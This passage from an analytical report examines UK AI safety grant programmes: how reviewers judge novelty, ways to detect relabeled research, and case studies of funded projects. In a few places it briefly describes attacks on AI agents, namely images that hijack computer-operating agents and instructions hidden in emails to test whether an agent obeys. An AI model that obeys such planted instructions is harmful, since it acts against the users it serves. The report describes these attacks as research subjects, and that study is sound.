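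Proposals that simply apply existing identity or reputation systems to AI agents are also out of scope. A human seller with terrible reviews can't easily become a different person, but an operator can copy an agent and give the copy a new name. A project that ignores this difference hasn't adapted its method to the new problem. A careful test of how badly an ordinary reputation system fails on agents could still be valuable, even though the system isn't new. The exclusion applies to "straightforward" uses, which leaves reviewers some discretion, and the agenda includes a call for reputation systems that agents can't easily manipulate.

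The remaining exclusions are AI that helps humans cooperate, unequal access to capable agents, purely conceptual or policy work, and commercial products. Most of these serve more to divide up the field than to prevent relabeling. But the rule against non-technical work excludes some imported projects, such as a legal study of who is liable when two companies' agents cause a loss together. That study would have been eligible under the British systemic call.

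All ten exclusions concern the proposed project rather than the team's earlier work. A group that has simulated markets of agents for years could submit its next planned experiment and satisfy every rule. The foundation lists eight considerations for choosing among eligible proposals, including fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact and cost. Novelty isn't listed separately, but feasibility and the team's expertise are, and both favour people who have done similar work. This may be deliberate, since a funder that wants evidence about agent markets has little reason to turn away the people who know most about them.

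### Who judges novelty

In the British call for systemic AI safety proposals, volunteers with little time did much of the work of recognising new research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ran the review. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), an open survey to recruit reviewers, asked people from universities, industry and charities to be available between 28 November and 5 December 2024. UKRI expected each reviewer to spend about three hours on the work.

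According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 external reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to a shortlist of 82. If 150 reviewers each spent three hours in total, and three of them read each of 300 applications, each reader would have had half an hour per application. That is enough time to judge a proposal, but hardly enough to read the team's last few papers and check whether the team has already done most of the proposed work.

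An expert panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the 82 shortlisted applications. The AI Safety Institute had told applicants that successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable", and that the panel would use all the assessment criteria, so novelty was only one of several qualities. In its later account of the panel, the institute mentions merit and potential impact. The institute made the final selection of 20 projects, using the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims.

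The people at each stage could easily disagree about what was new. A reviewer who works in a hospital may think a standard robustness test is original because she has never seen one. A machine-learning specialist would recognise the test, but might be just as impressed by a method that accident investigators consider routine. The institute was probably the best judge of whether a project repeated existing research on single models, since it had concentrated on models until then. But the outside reviewers had rejected nearly three quarters of the applications before the institute chose.

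The systemic call also let each person lead only one application, whereas the multi-agent call allows several. This limit saved reviewers' time, but it forced someone with both a retitled test and an ambitious new idea to choose between them. She might well have submitted the retitled test, because changing direction is difficult.

The AI Security Institute later asked for information that makes relabeling easier to spot. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the institute's 2025 general alignment call, tells applicants to list up to five relevant earlier outputs by the team. It also suggests that they answer "How would this work be novel?" in a problem statement of at most 500 words, which a reviewer can compare with the earlier outputs. The criteria require proposals to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work" and teams to have a suitable track record. The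 listed outputs could therefore support a team's track record but also show that its proposal is only incremental.

Both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project give shortlisted applicants a Research Sponsor, an expert who helps them refine the proposal before the final assessment. A good sponsor could turn a relabeled project into an extended one by asking what would happen with a second agent. A less demanding sponsor might only help the applicant word the original project better. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) says that the institute keeps sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias".

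The institute also encourages applicants rejected by the systemic call or the Challenge Fund to submit their projects to the Alignment Project, although it rejects exact duplicates of earlier Alignment Project applications. A researcher who first described a project as systemic safety might therefore describe it as alignment a year later. This isn't improper, but it suggests that the institute doesn't treat the categories as sharply separate.

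### Why good reviewers still fund familiar work

Even reviewers who are good at recognising new projects will fund many familiar ones if most applications are familiar. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 applications are new projects and the other 800 are relabeled, extended or imported. Reviewers fund 15% of the new projects and 5% of the rest, which gives 30 new projects and 40 others. The success rate is 7%, close to that of the British systemic call. New projects are three times as likely to be funded as the others, but they make up only 30 of the 70 funded projects, or 43%.

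The calculation is easier to see with ratios:

funded new ÷ funded other = (new applications ÷ other applications) × (success rate for new ÷ success rate for other)

In the example, this is 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or three new projects for every four others. If a larger budget raises both success rates in proportion, say to 30% and 10%, new projects would still be 43% of the portfolio. The table shows what does change this share.

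| Illustrative case | New applications | Other applications | New projects funded | Other projects funded | Share of funded projects that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 800 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Reviewers fund 30% of new projects instead of 15% | 200 | 800 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Twice as many applications are new | 400 | 600 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Exclusions remove half of the other applications | 200 | 400 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
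| Exclusions remove half of both groups | 100 | 400 | 15 | 20 | 43% |

In this example, the portfolio improves more when the funder attracts twice as many proposals for new work than when reviewers' preference for them doubles. Exclusions help only if they remove a larger share of familiar work than of new work. If a rule against toy systems removed equal shares of original theory and routine game experiments, the funder would read fewer proposals but fund the same mix of projects.

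When a funder reviews proposals in several stages, the reviewers' preferences at each stage multiply. If volunteers in the sift favour new projects by three to one, but a panel worried about feasibility favours familiar projects by three to two, the combined preference for new work is only two to one. In the example, the share of new projects would fall to a third.

Nobody seems to have published the real proportions for any of these calls, so the 43% is not an estimate of how much relabeling happens. The 40 other projects in the example also include extended and imported work, which a funder may want just as much.

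### Whether the work would have happened anyway

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers importance, neglectedness and tractability when deciding what to support. To judge neglectedness, it asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It gives the example of several research groups racing to solve the same problem, where the answer may be valuable but will probably arrive even without the foundation's money.

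The neglectedness test is stricter than the Challenge Fund's clause, if one reads the clause as applying to the applicant's own project. If the customer-service team has no other source of money, its project would satisfy the clause because it would not otherwise happen. But the project would fail the neglectedness test, because other laboratories study the same attacks and would probably produce similar results.

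The multi-agent call has a narrower version, which the funders call "philanthropic fit". Reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This should exclude tools that companies would pay for themselves. It is much less likely to exclude academic work that a university or another charity would have funded, because companies would not have paid for that work.

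All these tests require predicting what would happen without the grant. The funders could check at least some of these predictions afterwards, but their published rules mostly provide for other checks. Winners of the systemic grants must send quarterly updates, write a final report, and notify their project officer if spending differs from the annual plan by more than 5%. The institute's main measures of success for the first phase were whether it found promising directions for larger grants and whether the grantees came to share an understanding of the field.

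The Challenge Fund requires progress updates and a final evaluation report. For the Alignment Project, the institute uses the final report to check whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for large projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress towards the proposal's goals. These checks can catch a team that does nothing, but a relabeled project that was already nearly finished should pass them easily.

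There is no public evidence that the institute has checked, after making an award, whether the funded work met the Challenge Fund's additionality clause. It may ask grantees about this in private meetings or in the report template. If it doesn't, the clause can still affect which proposals win, but an applicant whose claim of additionality was wrong faces no visible consequence.

The British government has evaluated other research funding more thoroughly. UKRI (2026) published the final impact evaluation of a fund that covered 20 challenges in areas such as health, mobility and clean growth. The evaluation ran in phases alongside the fund. The last phase will be an econometric analysis, which could compare funded organisations with similar unfunded ones. A programme with 20 small grants has too few winners for such a comparison to give precise estimates.

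Following up with the applicants who narrowly lost would be easier. In the systemic call, 62 applications reached the expert panel but were not funded, and the institute reserved the right to keep applicants' data to evaluate the competition and get their feedback. It could email those applicants to ask what became of the research.

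## How to tell relabeled work from new work

Outsiders can't read the rejected applications to a funding call, and often can't read the winning ones. They usually have a list of project titles, perhaps with short summaries, and the project leaders' earlier papers. A coder (someone who sorts the projects into categories) can use these to tell many relabeled projects from extended, imported and new ones, as long as the coder may also answer "cannot be told".

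### Comparing a project with the team's earlier papers

The coder first collects the papers that the project's leaders published in the three to five years before the award. She marks any that appeared after the funder announced the call, because a team preparing an application may have published a pilot study that uses the call's terms. The British systemic grants opened five months after they were announced, which was enough time to post a short paper.

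If several people lead a project, the coder compares it with each leader's papers separately. For example, an economist who models bank failures might work with a computer scientist who tests AI agents. If the coder pooled their papers, every part of the joint project would resemble earlier work, even though neither leader could have done it alone.

She then compares three things: the question, the method, and the test setting (the models, people and data). Suppose a team wins a systemic safety grant for a project called "Systemic resilience of AI-supported emergency care". According to its summary, the team will measure how often an AI assistant misjudges a patient's urgency when the patient describes symptoms in an unusual way, and how often nurses in a simulated emergency department notice the mistake. Over the previous four years, the team published six papers on how medical language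 models respond to reworded symptoms.

| | Earlier papers | Funded project | Coder's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does rewording change the urgency rating? | Does it change the rating, and do nurses catch the error? | Partly new |
| Method | Reword descriptions and count changed ratings | The same, then count the errors that nurses correct | Partly new |
| Test setting | A model alone, with 2,000 written descriptions | The same descriptions, with nurses in a simulated department | Partly new |

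Next, the coder deletes only the words in the summary that claim membership of the category, here "systemic" and "resilience". She keeps words for things the team will study, such as "nurses". The remaining text still makes sense, but this doesn't count against the project, because a clear summary shouldn't depend on slogans. The coder then checks whether the remaining text describes work the team has already done. This project differs from the team's earlier papers because it involves nurses. If the summary had mentioned only the misjudged ratings, the remaining text would have described those papers.

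The coder also asks whether the result could bear on the category's premise, which for systemic safety is that society can absorb the failures that occur. The coder can check this by imagining two opposite results. A safety case for the assistant can rely partly on the staff if nurses catch 95% of the errors, but not if they catch 40%. The rate of misjudged ratings would give the hospital information only about the model. The AI Safety Institute made the same distinction for applicants in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024).

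The coder should record whether a project bears on the premise in a separate column, because both relabeled and new projects can do so or fail to. For example, a robustness team might use a systemic grant to try interpretability on a single model for the first time. This work is new for the team but has no bearing on the systemic premise. It fits none of the four outcomes, so the coder should report that it falls outside the category.

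The emergency-care project is an extended project because the team applies its existing method to a question that arises only when staff work with the assistant. A project that keeps the question and method but changes the setting is harder to classify. One reasonable rule is to count the new setting as a change only if the researchers can observe something there that they couldn't observe before. Under this rule, a project that just translated the 2,000 descriptions into Welsh would normally be relabeled work, but one that moved the test to a department where nurses can overrule the assistant would not.

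Plans also change after the award. Suppose the team budgets £150,000 for testing the model and £30,000 for the nurses, and then the hospital withdraws. The team would probably publish a seventh paper on reworded symptoms. The coder should therefore classify the project twice, as extended when proposed and as relabeled when delivered.

Delivered work is hard to classify when reports stay private. Winners of the British systemic grants send their final reports to the funder, but the AI Safety Institute also told applicants that recipients must make every reasonable effort to share their findings publicly and release any software under an open-source licence. Software can be better evidence than a report because a reviewer can check whether the team reused its old test files.

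### Titles, missing papers and disagreement between coders

A title is weak evidence even when it sounds specific. In *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the AI Security Institute lists each project's leaders, organisations and title, and describes the portfolio under seven broad headings. From the title alone, "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies" could be a tool for investors, a test of one model's financial advice, or a study of what happens when thousands of investors follow the same advice. A coder who has only the title should answer "cannot be told".

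She will probably have to give this answer more often for companies than for universities, because many companies don't publish papers. The winners of the systemic grants include staff at several companies, so leaving unclassified projects out of the total would bias the result towards academic teams. A range is better. If 4 of 20 projects are relabeled, 10 are not, and 6 can't be classified, the relabeled share is between 20% and 50%.

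Even with good information, two coders may disagree. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) offers a discouraging comparison from ordinary grant review. The unit, a government team that studies how research funding works, ran a trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the consistency of the scores was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. The standard formula for averaging several ratings is

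r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the consistency of one reviewer's scores and r_k that of the average of k reviewers. A consistency of 0.4 with three reviewers implies that r is about 0.18, and the formula then predicts 0.67 with nine, close to what the unit found. A single reviewer's score would therefore say little about how another reviewer would score the same proposal.

Those reviewers were judging how good a proposal was. Coders answer narrower questions, such as whether a team has used the same patient descriptions before, and should agree more often. Deciding whether two projects address the same question takes more judgement. At least two coders should work independently, following rules they wrote before seeing the projects, and publish how often they disagreed.

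The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two coders agree on 16 of 20 projects, and each calls four-fifths of the projects "not relabeled". Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, so 80% agreement is only modestly better than chance.

Reviewers could follow the same procedure before a funder makes its awards, but only if they know who the applicants are. In a summary of its experiments with peer review, UKRI (2025) describes double anonymisation, in which assessors and applicants don't know each other's identity. This may reduce bias against particular groups of applicants, but it would prevent reviewers from looking up a team's earlier papers. A funder that wanted both anonymous review and this check could have its staff look for continuity with the earlier papers after the scoring.

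### Measuring similarity with software

Reading every team's papers takes a long time, and software can do a rough version of the comparison. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Let f be the vector for the funded project's abstract and c the average of the vectors for the team's earlier abstracts. Their cosine similarity is

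s = (f · c) / (|f| × |c|)

To calculate f · c, the software multiplies each number in f by the matching number in c and adds the results. It then divides the sum by the lengths of the two vectors, |f| and |c|. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A similarity of 0.75 means little by itself, because some teams change subject every year and others never do. The software therefore measures the team's normal drift by comparing each earlier paper with the average of the papers from preceding years. If these similarities have mean m and standard deviation d, then

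z = (m − s) / d

measures how unusual the funded project is for that team. Suppose a team published one paper a year for five years, and the last four had similarities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.86 to the work before them. Then m is 0.85 and d is about 0.042. A funded project with a similarity of 0.83 has a z of about 0.5, which is well within the team's normal drift. One with a similarity of 0.75 has a z of 2.4, which looks like a change of direction.

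Four comparisons are too few to be confident that a project departs from the team's usual drift. If that drift follows a bell curve, the project needs a z of about 3.6 to fall outside the range that should contain 95% of the team's ordinary papers. With twenty earlier comparisons, a z of about 2.1 would be enough. The method therefore works best for large, productive groups and worst for small or new ones.

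A more serious problem is that a team can change its vocabulary without changing its research. As a simplified example, suppose the software counts shared terms instead of using an embedding model, and every abstract contains ten terms, each used once. Six describe the method and setting, such as "hidden instruction" and "customer email", and four describe the purpose, such as "robustness". The cosine similarity of two abstracts is then the number of terms they share divided by ten.

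| Funded project | Method and setting terms kept | Purpose terms kept | Similarity, all terms | Similarity, method and setting terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, new vocabulary | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| New test, old vocabulary | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

When the software scores all the terms together, the retitled test and the new test get the same score. Scoring the method terms and setting terms separately shows the difference. Swapping in synonyms affects an embedding model less than it affects a count of terms. But "robustness" and "multi-agent ecosystem" aren't synonyms, so replacing one with the other will still change the embedding.

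Applicants can also reword their methods, for example by calling a hidden instruction in an email "an adversarial inter-agent message". To counter this, reviewers can rewrite every abstract in a fixed form before embedding it, stating who acts, what the researchers change and what they count. The customer-service test then reads, "One agent reads emails. Researchers hide instructions in some of them and count how often the agent obeys." This description stays the same when the applicant retitles the work. A language model could do the rewriting, but someone should check a sample in case the model copies the applicant's vocabulary.

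Even a perfect method score can't distinguish a relabeled project from an extended one, because both reuse the team's method. The software also has to score the question and the setting, and a coder still has to judge whether the question arises only within the category.

Vocabulary also changes across the whole field. If most safety researchers began writing about "agents" in the same year, funded teams would seem to have changed topics even if the grants had no effect. Comparing them with similar teams that received no grants helps correct for this. If similarity to earlier work falls by 0.10 among funded teams and by 0.07 among unfunded ones, only the remaining 0.03 might be due to the funding.

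There seems to be no settled measure of novelty for coders to adopt. In 2025 the UK Metascience Unit was still running a global competition to find and validate AI-based indicators of novelty. For now, similarity scores are probably most useful for deciding which projects a person should read first.

### What maps of the whole field can add

To judge whether a team's approach is new to the safety field, the coder needs an overview of what everyone else has done, because the team's own papers can't show this. One place to start is the yearly "Shallow Review of AI Safety", although its editorial, *AI in 2025* (2025), is mostly a personal assessment of how far AI has progressed. For projects imported from other fields, the coder also needs to search outside AI. The AI Safety Institute, for example, wanted the systemic grants to attract people from safety science, the branch of engineering that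 studies how to make systems and infrastructure safer.

For a more systematic comparison, a researcher could embed the abstracts of several thousand safety papers, group them by similarity, and count the papers in each group by year. A project in a group that was almost empty before 2024 might be new work.

Such a map can't detect relabeling by itself, because the software would again group papers partly by their vocabulary. For example, multi-agent papers might rise from 40 to 100 a year while single-model robustness papers fall from 200 to 140. Those totals would be the same whether researchers had moved sixty papers' worth of effort to a new subject or relabeled sixty papers they would have written anyway.

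### How economists measured relabeling in China

Economists studying Chinese companies had a similar problem, but they had tax records that showed which expenses companies had renamed. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied InnoCom, a programme in which companies paid 15% tax on their profits if they spent a large enough share of their revenue on research and development and met some other conditions. The standard rate was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. From 2008, the required share was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

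A company just below the threshold could do more research or reclassify other spending as research. For example, a hypothetical company with sales of 100 million yuan falls in the 4% group. It spends 3 million on research and 5 million on other administration. If it moves 1 million of office costs into the research account, it reports 4 million of research and reaches the threshold. Its other reported administrative costs fall to 4 million, and the total stays at 8 million.

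Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in companies' tax returns. Unusually many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold. To check that the tax cut was the cause, they looked at companies that the incentive hadn't affected before 2008. They estimated that the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25% among large companies, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones.

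The economists then examined other administrative costs, which Chinese companies report in the same broad account as research. These costs dropped sharply at the thresholds, as they would if companies had relabeled some of them as research. The economists also looked for companies relabeling other kinds of expenses or shifting sales from one year to another, and found no evidence of either.

In a fitted model where each company chooses between doing more research and renaming other costs, relabeling accounted for an estimated 24.2% of reported research spending on average. The sharp drop in other costs is good evidence that relabeling took place, but the estimated share depends on the model's assumptions about what research and relabeling cost each company.

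That percentage shouldn't be applied to AI safety grants, because a company gets the whole tax cut by crossing a published line, whereas an applicant has to persuade reviewers. A coder also can't identify relabeling just from a drop in a team's old kind of work. In the tax case, a drop in office costs at the threshold is suspicious because office costs aren't research under any name. But a team that stops publishing robustness papers after winning a multi-agent grant may have done exactly what the funder wanted. The coder still has to compare what the team did before and after the grant.

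When Chen and colleagues used their model to simulate other versions of the programme, a larger tax cut attracted companies for which real research was harder to expand and relabeling more tempting. The earlier calculation, in which larger grants favour changing direction, assumed the same applicants whatever the grant size. But a larger grant may make each applicant more willing to change while also attracting applicants who find changing very difficult. The simulations also suggest that a funder can discourage relabeling by checking a smaller number of recipients closely. The AI Security Institute is well placed to do this because it has only 20 projects to check.

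### Measuring what happens without the grant

Similarity measures can show that a project is new, but not that the grant caused it. To measure additionality, researchers need to compare funded applicants with similar applicants who didn't get the money.

They could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers. If 90% of the winners carry out the proposed research and 50% of the losers do so anyway, 40% of the winning projects appear to have happened only because of the grants. The two groups should differ little in quality if the funder strictly follows the ranking. In the British systemic call, however, the institute didn't select on the panel's judgement alone. A strong application could have lost because it resembled another one, so the comparison would be less reliable there.

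The researchers would also have to decide how to treat losers who found money elsewhere, which *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) advises specifying in advance. Losers funded by another charity are evidence about additionality, because their projects didn't need this grant. But some losers may have applied to the same institute's Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's list of clarification questions for that programme includes whether rejected systemic applicants can reuse their applications. If any of them won, the comparison would understate the importance of the institute's funding as a whole.

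A lottery would make the groups more comparable. In partial randomisation, the funder typically accepts the best applications, rejects the weakest, and draws lots among those near the cutoff. Winners and losers of the draw then differ only by chance.

The AI Security Institute reserved the right to use a lottery in the first stage of the systemic call, but it isn't clear whether it did. When it announced the winners, it credited external reviewers with choosing the 82 shortlisted applications and didn't mention a lottery. UKRI mentioned only viewing and scoring applications when it asked for reviewers. Neither account rules out a lottery among borderline applications.

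Even if there was a draw, studying it would have taught the institute very little about additionality. Only 20 of the 82 shortlisted applications (24%) won grants, so if a grant raised the chance of the research taking place by 40 percentage points, being shortlisted would raise it by only about 10 points. If 60 borderline applications entered the draw and 30 were shortlisted, the margin of error could be around 25 points. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% with the 90% power that Stafford and colleagues recommend, the draw would need more than 1,000 applications, but the whole call received just over 300.

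A lottery at the final stage would be much more informative. Suppose the panel judges 40 applications good enough and the institute funds 20 of them at random. If 18 of the funded teams and 10 of the unfunded teams carry out the research, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26 points. A study of that size could establish that some projects happened only because of the grants, but not whether that was true of a fifth of them or more than half.

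Funders have mostly studied lotteries as a way to make better or fairer decisions, with unimpressive results. UKRI (2025) analysed a scheme run by the Natural Environment Research Council, which funds environmental science, and found some evidence that it was less biased than its predecessors. But the difference was small and depended heavily on the outcome of the draw. A lottery also can't correct bias in choosing which applications enter it. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that the evidence didn't show partial randomisation to be a highly effective funding tool.

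Coe adds in *Metascience comes of age* that two applications reviewers score 0.2 marks apart presumably differ in some way, and that a funder willing to ignore a gap of 0.2 marks has no obvious reason to act on a gap of one mark or ten. This is a reasonable objection to choosing projects by lottery. But a funder that wants to measure additionality needs only a fair comparison, which a lottery provides even if it selects projects no better than a panel would.

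The AI Security Institute could learn about relabeling without a lottery. Stafford and colleagues point out that the amount of data depends on which outcome a researcher studies. In their example, a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate provides only 10 awards for studying what winners achieve, but all 100 applications for studying how novel the proposals are. The institute could have two coders classify each of its roughly 300 systemic applications as relabeled, extended, imported, new or impossible to tell. It would then know what kinds of work applicants had proposed and whether its reviewers had favoured new work.

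## What the British systemic safety grants funded

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute awarded its first systemic safety grants to 20 projects. The list of winners is the best public evidence of what the call funded. If the suspicion about relabeling is right, many of the projects are likely to test or repair single AI models but be described as systemic. Or the winners might mostly be social scientists and safety engineers continuing work that is established in their own fields but new to AI safety.

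### The 20 projects

The table lists the winners in the AI Security Institute's order. A dagger marks a guess based only on the project's title and the institute's short description of its themes, without checking later publications. Strictly, the outcome for these 16 projects is "cannot be told". None of the guesses is "relabeled", because that judgement requires checking the team's earlier papers.

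| Leads | Subject | Object of study | Provisional outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibi, Torr, Mahdi | Safety of agents that operate computers | Agent | Extended, or outside the category |
| Babuta, Janjeva, Stockwell | Disinformation during security incidents | Public | Imported† |
| Serb, Prodromakis | AI guide for investment strategies | Unclear | Cannot be told† |
| Miceli-Barone, Belle, Cohen | Agents in competitive and cooperative games | Agents | Extended or imported† |
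| Sheil, Schooling, Ganesh | AI in the public sector | Organisations | Imported† |
| Bentley, Meadow, Wavell | Workforce skills for cyber-physical systems | Organisations | Imported† |
| Macrae | Learning from AI incidents | Sectors | Imported, before the call |
| Liza, Ahmed, Deane | Resilience and accountability in "AI navigation" | Unclear | Cannot be told† |
| Neff | AI safety in workplaces | Organisations | Imported† |
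| Shuaib | Oversight of language models in clinics | Organisations | Imported or extended† |
| Keers, Liu, McCarroll | Agentic AI in judicial decisions | Unclear | Cannot be told† |
| Kogias, Haddadi | Confidential AI inference | Computing infrastructure | Imported |
| Thomson, Waine | AI in high-hazard industries | Sector | Imported† |
| McGill, Jones, Guha | AI in wearable devices | Public | Imported† |
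| Bronstein, Rabbany, Huang | Agents for checking information | Agent | Cannot be told† |
| Hawes, Chang | Hard choices | Model | Imported |
| Lu, Palade, Davis | Synthetic data for autonomous vehicles | Model | Cannot be told† |
| Ehsan, Stilgoe, Milford | Models that locate where a photo was taken | Model | Extended or imported† |
| Zaidi, Nizami, Hafeez | Cooperation among agents in telecoms | Agents | Extended or imported† |
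| Du | Cooperation in systems of generative agents | Agents | Extended or imported† |

Eight of the titles suggest work on models or agents, and eight suggest work on organisations, sectors or the public. Three could be either, and the project by Kogias and Haddadi is about the computers that models run on. The portfolio therefore splits roughly in half, but the titles are an unreliable guide to individual projects. For example, the institute describes part of its work on misinformation as tools that help users judge how reliable content is. It is probably referring to "Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity", though that title suggests an attempt to improve an agent.

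The titles don't show every project's subject. The institute says the portfolio covers healthcare, finance, law, education, transport and high-hazard industries, and all of these except education match a title. By elimination, the education project might be the one by Liza, Ahmed and Deane, titled "Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation", but a coder couldn't guess that from the title.

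Interpretability does not appear in any of the titles or in the fuller descriptions of the projects led by Bibi, Kogias and Haddadi, and Hawes and Chang. Two titles, Bibi's and Du's, mention evaluation. If the call funded established safety research under a new name, that research is probably in evaluation and robustness.

### An agent that operates a computer

The project by Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford is probably the closest to established AI safety research. It studies agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Bibi leads a group that works on the robustness and certification of large models. In *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, published by Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, he said he planned to develop new evaluation methods, search for weaknesses, and make progress towards certifying and defending these agents. He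 expected the grant to advance an "important line of research", which suggests the line already existed.

Certification is more ambitious than evaluation, because a certifier tries to prove that no case within stated limits will cause a failure, or that failures are rarer than some bound. Agents make this harder because they take many steps. Suppose a team can guarantee that each step goes wrong with a probability of at most 1%. Without further assumptions, it can guarantee only that the probability of at least one step going wrong in a 50-step task is at most 50%, which is nearly useless. A team that moves from certifying single answers to certifying agents therefore has a new problem to solve, even if it uses the same mathematics.

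One paper connected with the grant is already public. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), which Torr and Bibi co-wrote, showed that altered images can hijack agents of this kind and warned that such attacks might spread from one user to another. The paper describes its work as extending existing research on image models to agents. It acknowledges a "UK AISI Fast Grant", presumably the systemic grant, because the AI Safety Institute first called the programme "Systemic AI safety fast grants".

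The timing suggests that the grant didn't cause this paper. The paper first appeared in March 2025, and the government had planned to issue the first grants in February, according to Werner (2024) in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, a post on an AI auditing consultancy's blog. Even if the money arrived on schedule, a month is hardly long enough to design and run a study like this, so the team must have done most of the work beforehand. The grant may have made more difference to the certification work, which was still ahead.

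Bibi's group had other funders before and after the institute's grant. He received research awards from Amazon in 2022 and Google in 2024. In *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science reports a later 36-month project on safe agents with King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, and a European cybersecurity award worth €582,000 to Oxford. A good seed grant should lead to larger grants like these, but a group that several funders want to support might also have done the work without the institute.

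The project is in scope under *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, in which the institute invited research on threats from agents that developers can't address before deployment, including threats that arise between an agent and the world. It is an extended project, since an agent that acts on a computer can fail in ways that a model producing text can't. The paper wouldn't pass the stricter test, which requires results that show how well society absorbs failures, because Aichberger and colleagues tested individual agents and didn't measure how far an attack would spread. A later study of that spread might pass the stricter test.

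### Keeping models and data confidential

"C3Infer: A Framework for Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference", a project by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London, is about the computers used for inference, which means running a trained model. Its title, too, sounds like research on models.

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a company's model, which runs on a cloud provider's machines. The hospital doesn't want the notes to leak, the company doesn't want anyone to copy the model's weights, and neither wants to trust the cloud provider. Some processors offer confidential virtual machines, which are sealed-off sections of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The processor can also attest to what is running inside one by providing signed evidence that outsiders can check.

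The software that must work correctly to keep the secret is part of the trusted computing base, which engineers usually try to shrink because less code means fewer bugs. The c3infer project's website, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, describes an additional approach, which is to restrict which components can communicate and let outsiders verify the restrictions. For the hospital, one sealed section could remove names from the notes, and a second could run the model and be allowed to send its output only to the hospital. A bug in the second section would then be much less dangerous, because the section couldn't send what it had read anywhere else.

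This project's website lists a vision paper from a 2025 workshop, a paper on communication between confidential machines, a paper on building trustworthy workflows from mutually distrusting components, and code that runs on Arm processors' confidential-computing features. None of the three titles mentions AI, and the same protections would work for a payroll system. The leads carried over confidential computing, an established branch of computer security, and added a way of connecting sealed components, with AI inference as the application.

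C3Infer is a project imported from another field, not model-level work with a systemic title. The researchers don't study how a model behaves or try to change it. The project fits the institute's interest in infrastructure, though a sceptic could fairly say that it protects data whether or not AI is involved.

### A philosopher's theory of hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, thinks that AI designers misunderstand values. They assume that, given two options, either the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Chang argues for a fourth possibility, called parity. For example, a student might be unable to decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. If the two careers were equal, an extra £100 a year for lawyers should make law the better choice. For most people it wouldn't, so the careers aren't equal, even though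 the student can compare them.

A program that gives each option a single score can't represent this, because the smallest bonus would break a tie between equal scores. One alternative is to give the program a range of acceptable weights. Suppose job candidate A scores 8 for research and 5 for teaching, and candidate B the reverse. If research counts for 40% of the total, B wins by 6.8 to 6.2, and if it counts for 60%, A wins by the same margin. If the employer would accept any weight in that range, neither candidate is the clear winner, and adding 0.1 to both of A's scores doesn't change that. The program can then hand the decision to a person. This simplifies Chang's view, because she distinguishes parity from a lack of information, such as not knowing the right weights.

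She and the roboticist Nick Hawes used the systemic grant to try to build such a system. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project using "toy" models, with a team that includes engineers, a logician and a researcher from Google DeepMind. In the recruitment strand, the software flags a hard choice and prompts the hiring committee to say which values matter in this case. The committee's answer shapes how the software behaves later. The team is also prototyping an app to help individuals with their own hard choices.

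The theory is much older than the software. Chang had applied it to AI in print by 2024, and Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a talk on 13 February 2025 in which Chang set out "two fundamental mistakes about human values embedded in AI design". The project is new in trying to make a machine recognise parity and act on it. The idea would be familiar in a philosophy department but is unusual in an AI safety laboratory, so the project counts as imported.

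Chang's project is also clearly about models. Chang wants to change AI "at the design level" and doubts that regulation is enough. In announcing the grants, the institute described this theme as improving AI decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which is hard to distinguish from model safety. The clearest example of model-level work in the portfolio therefore comes from a philosopher rather than a team with a long record in alignment.

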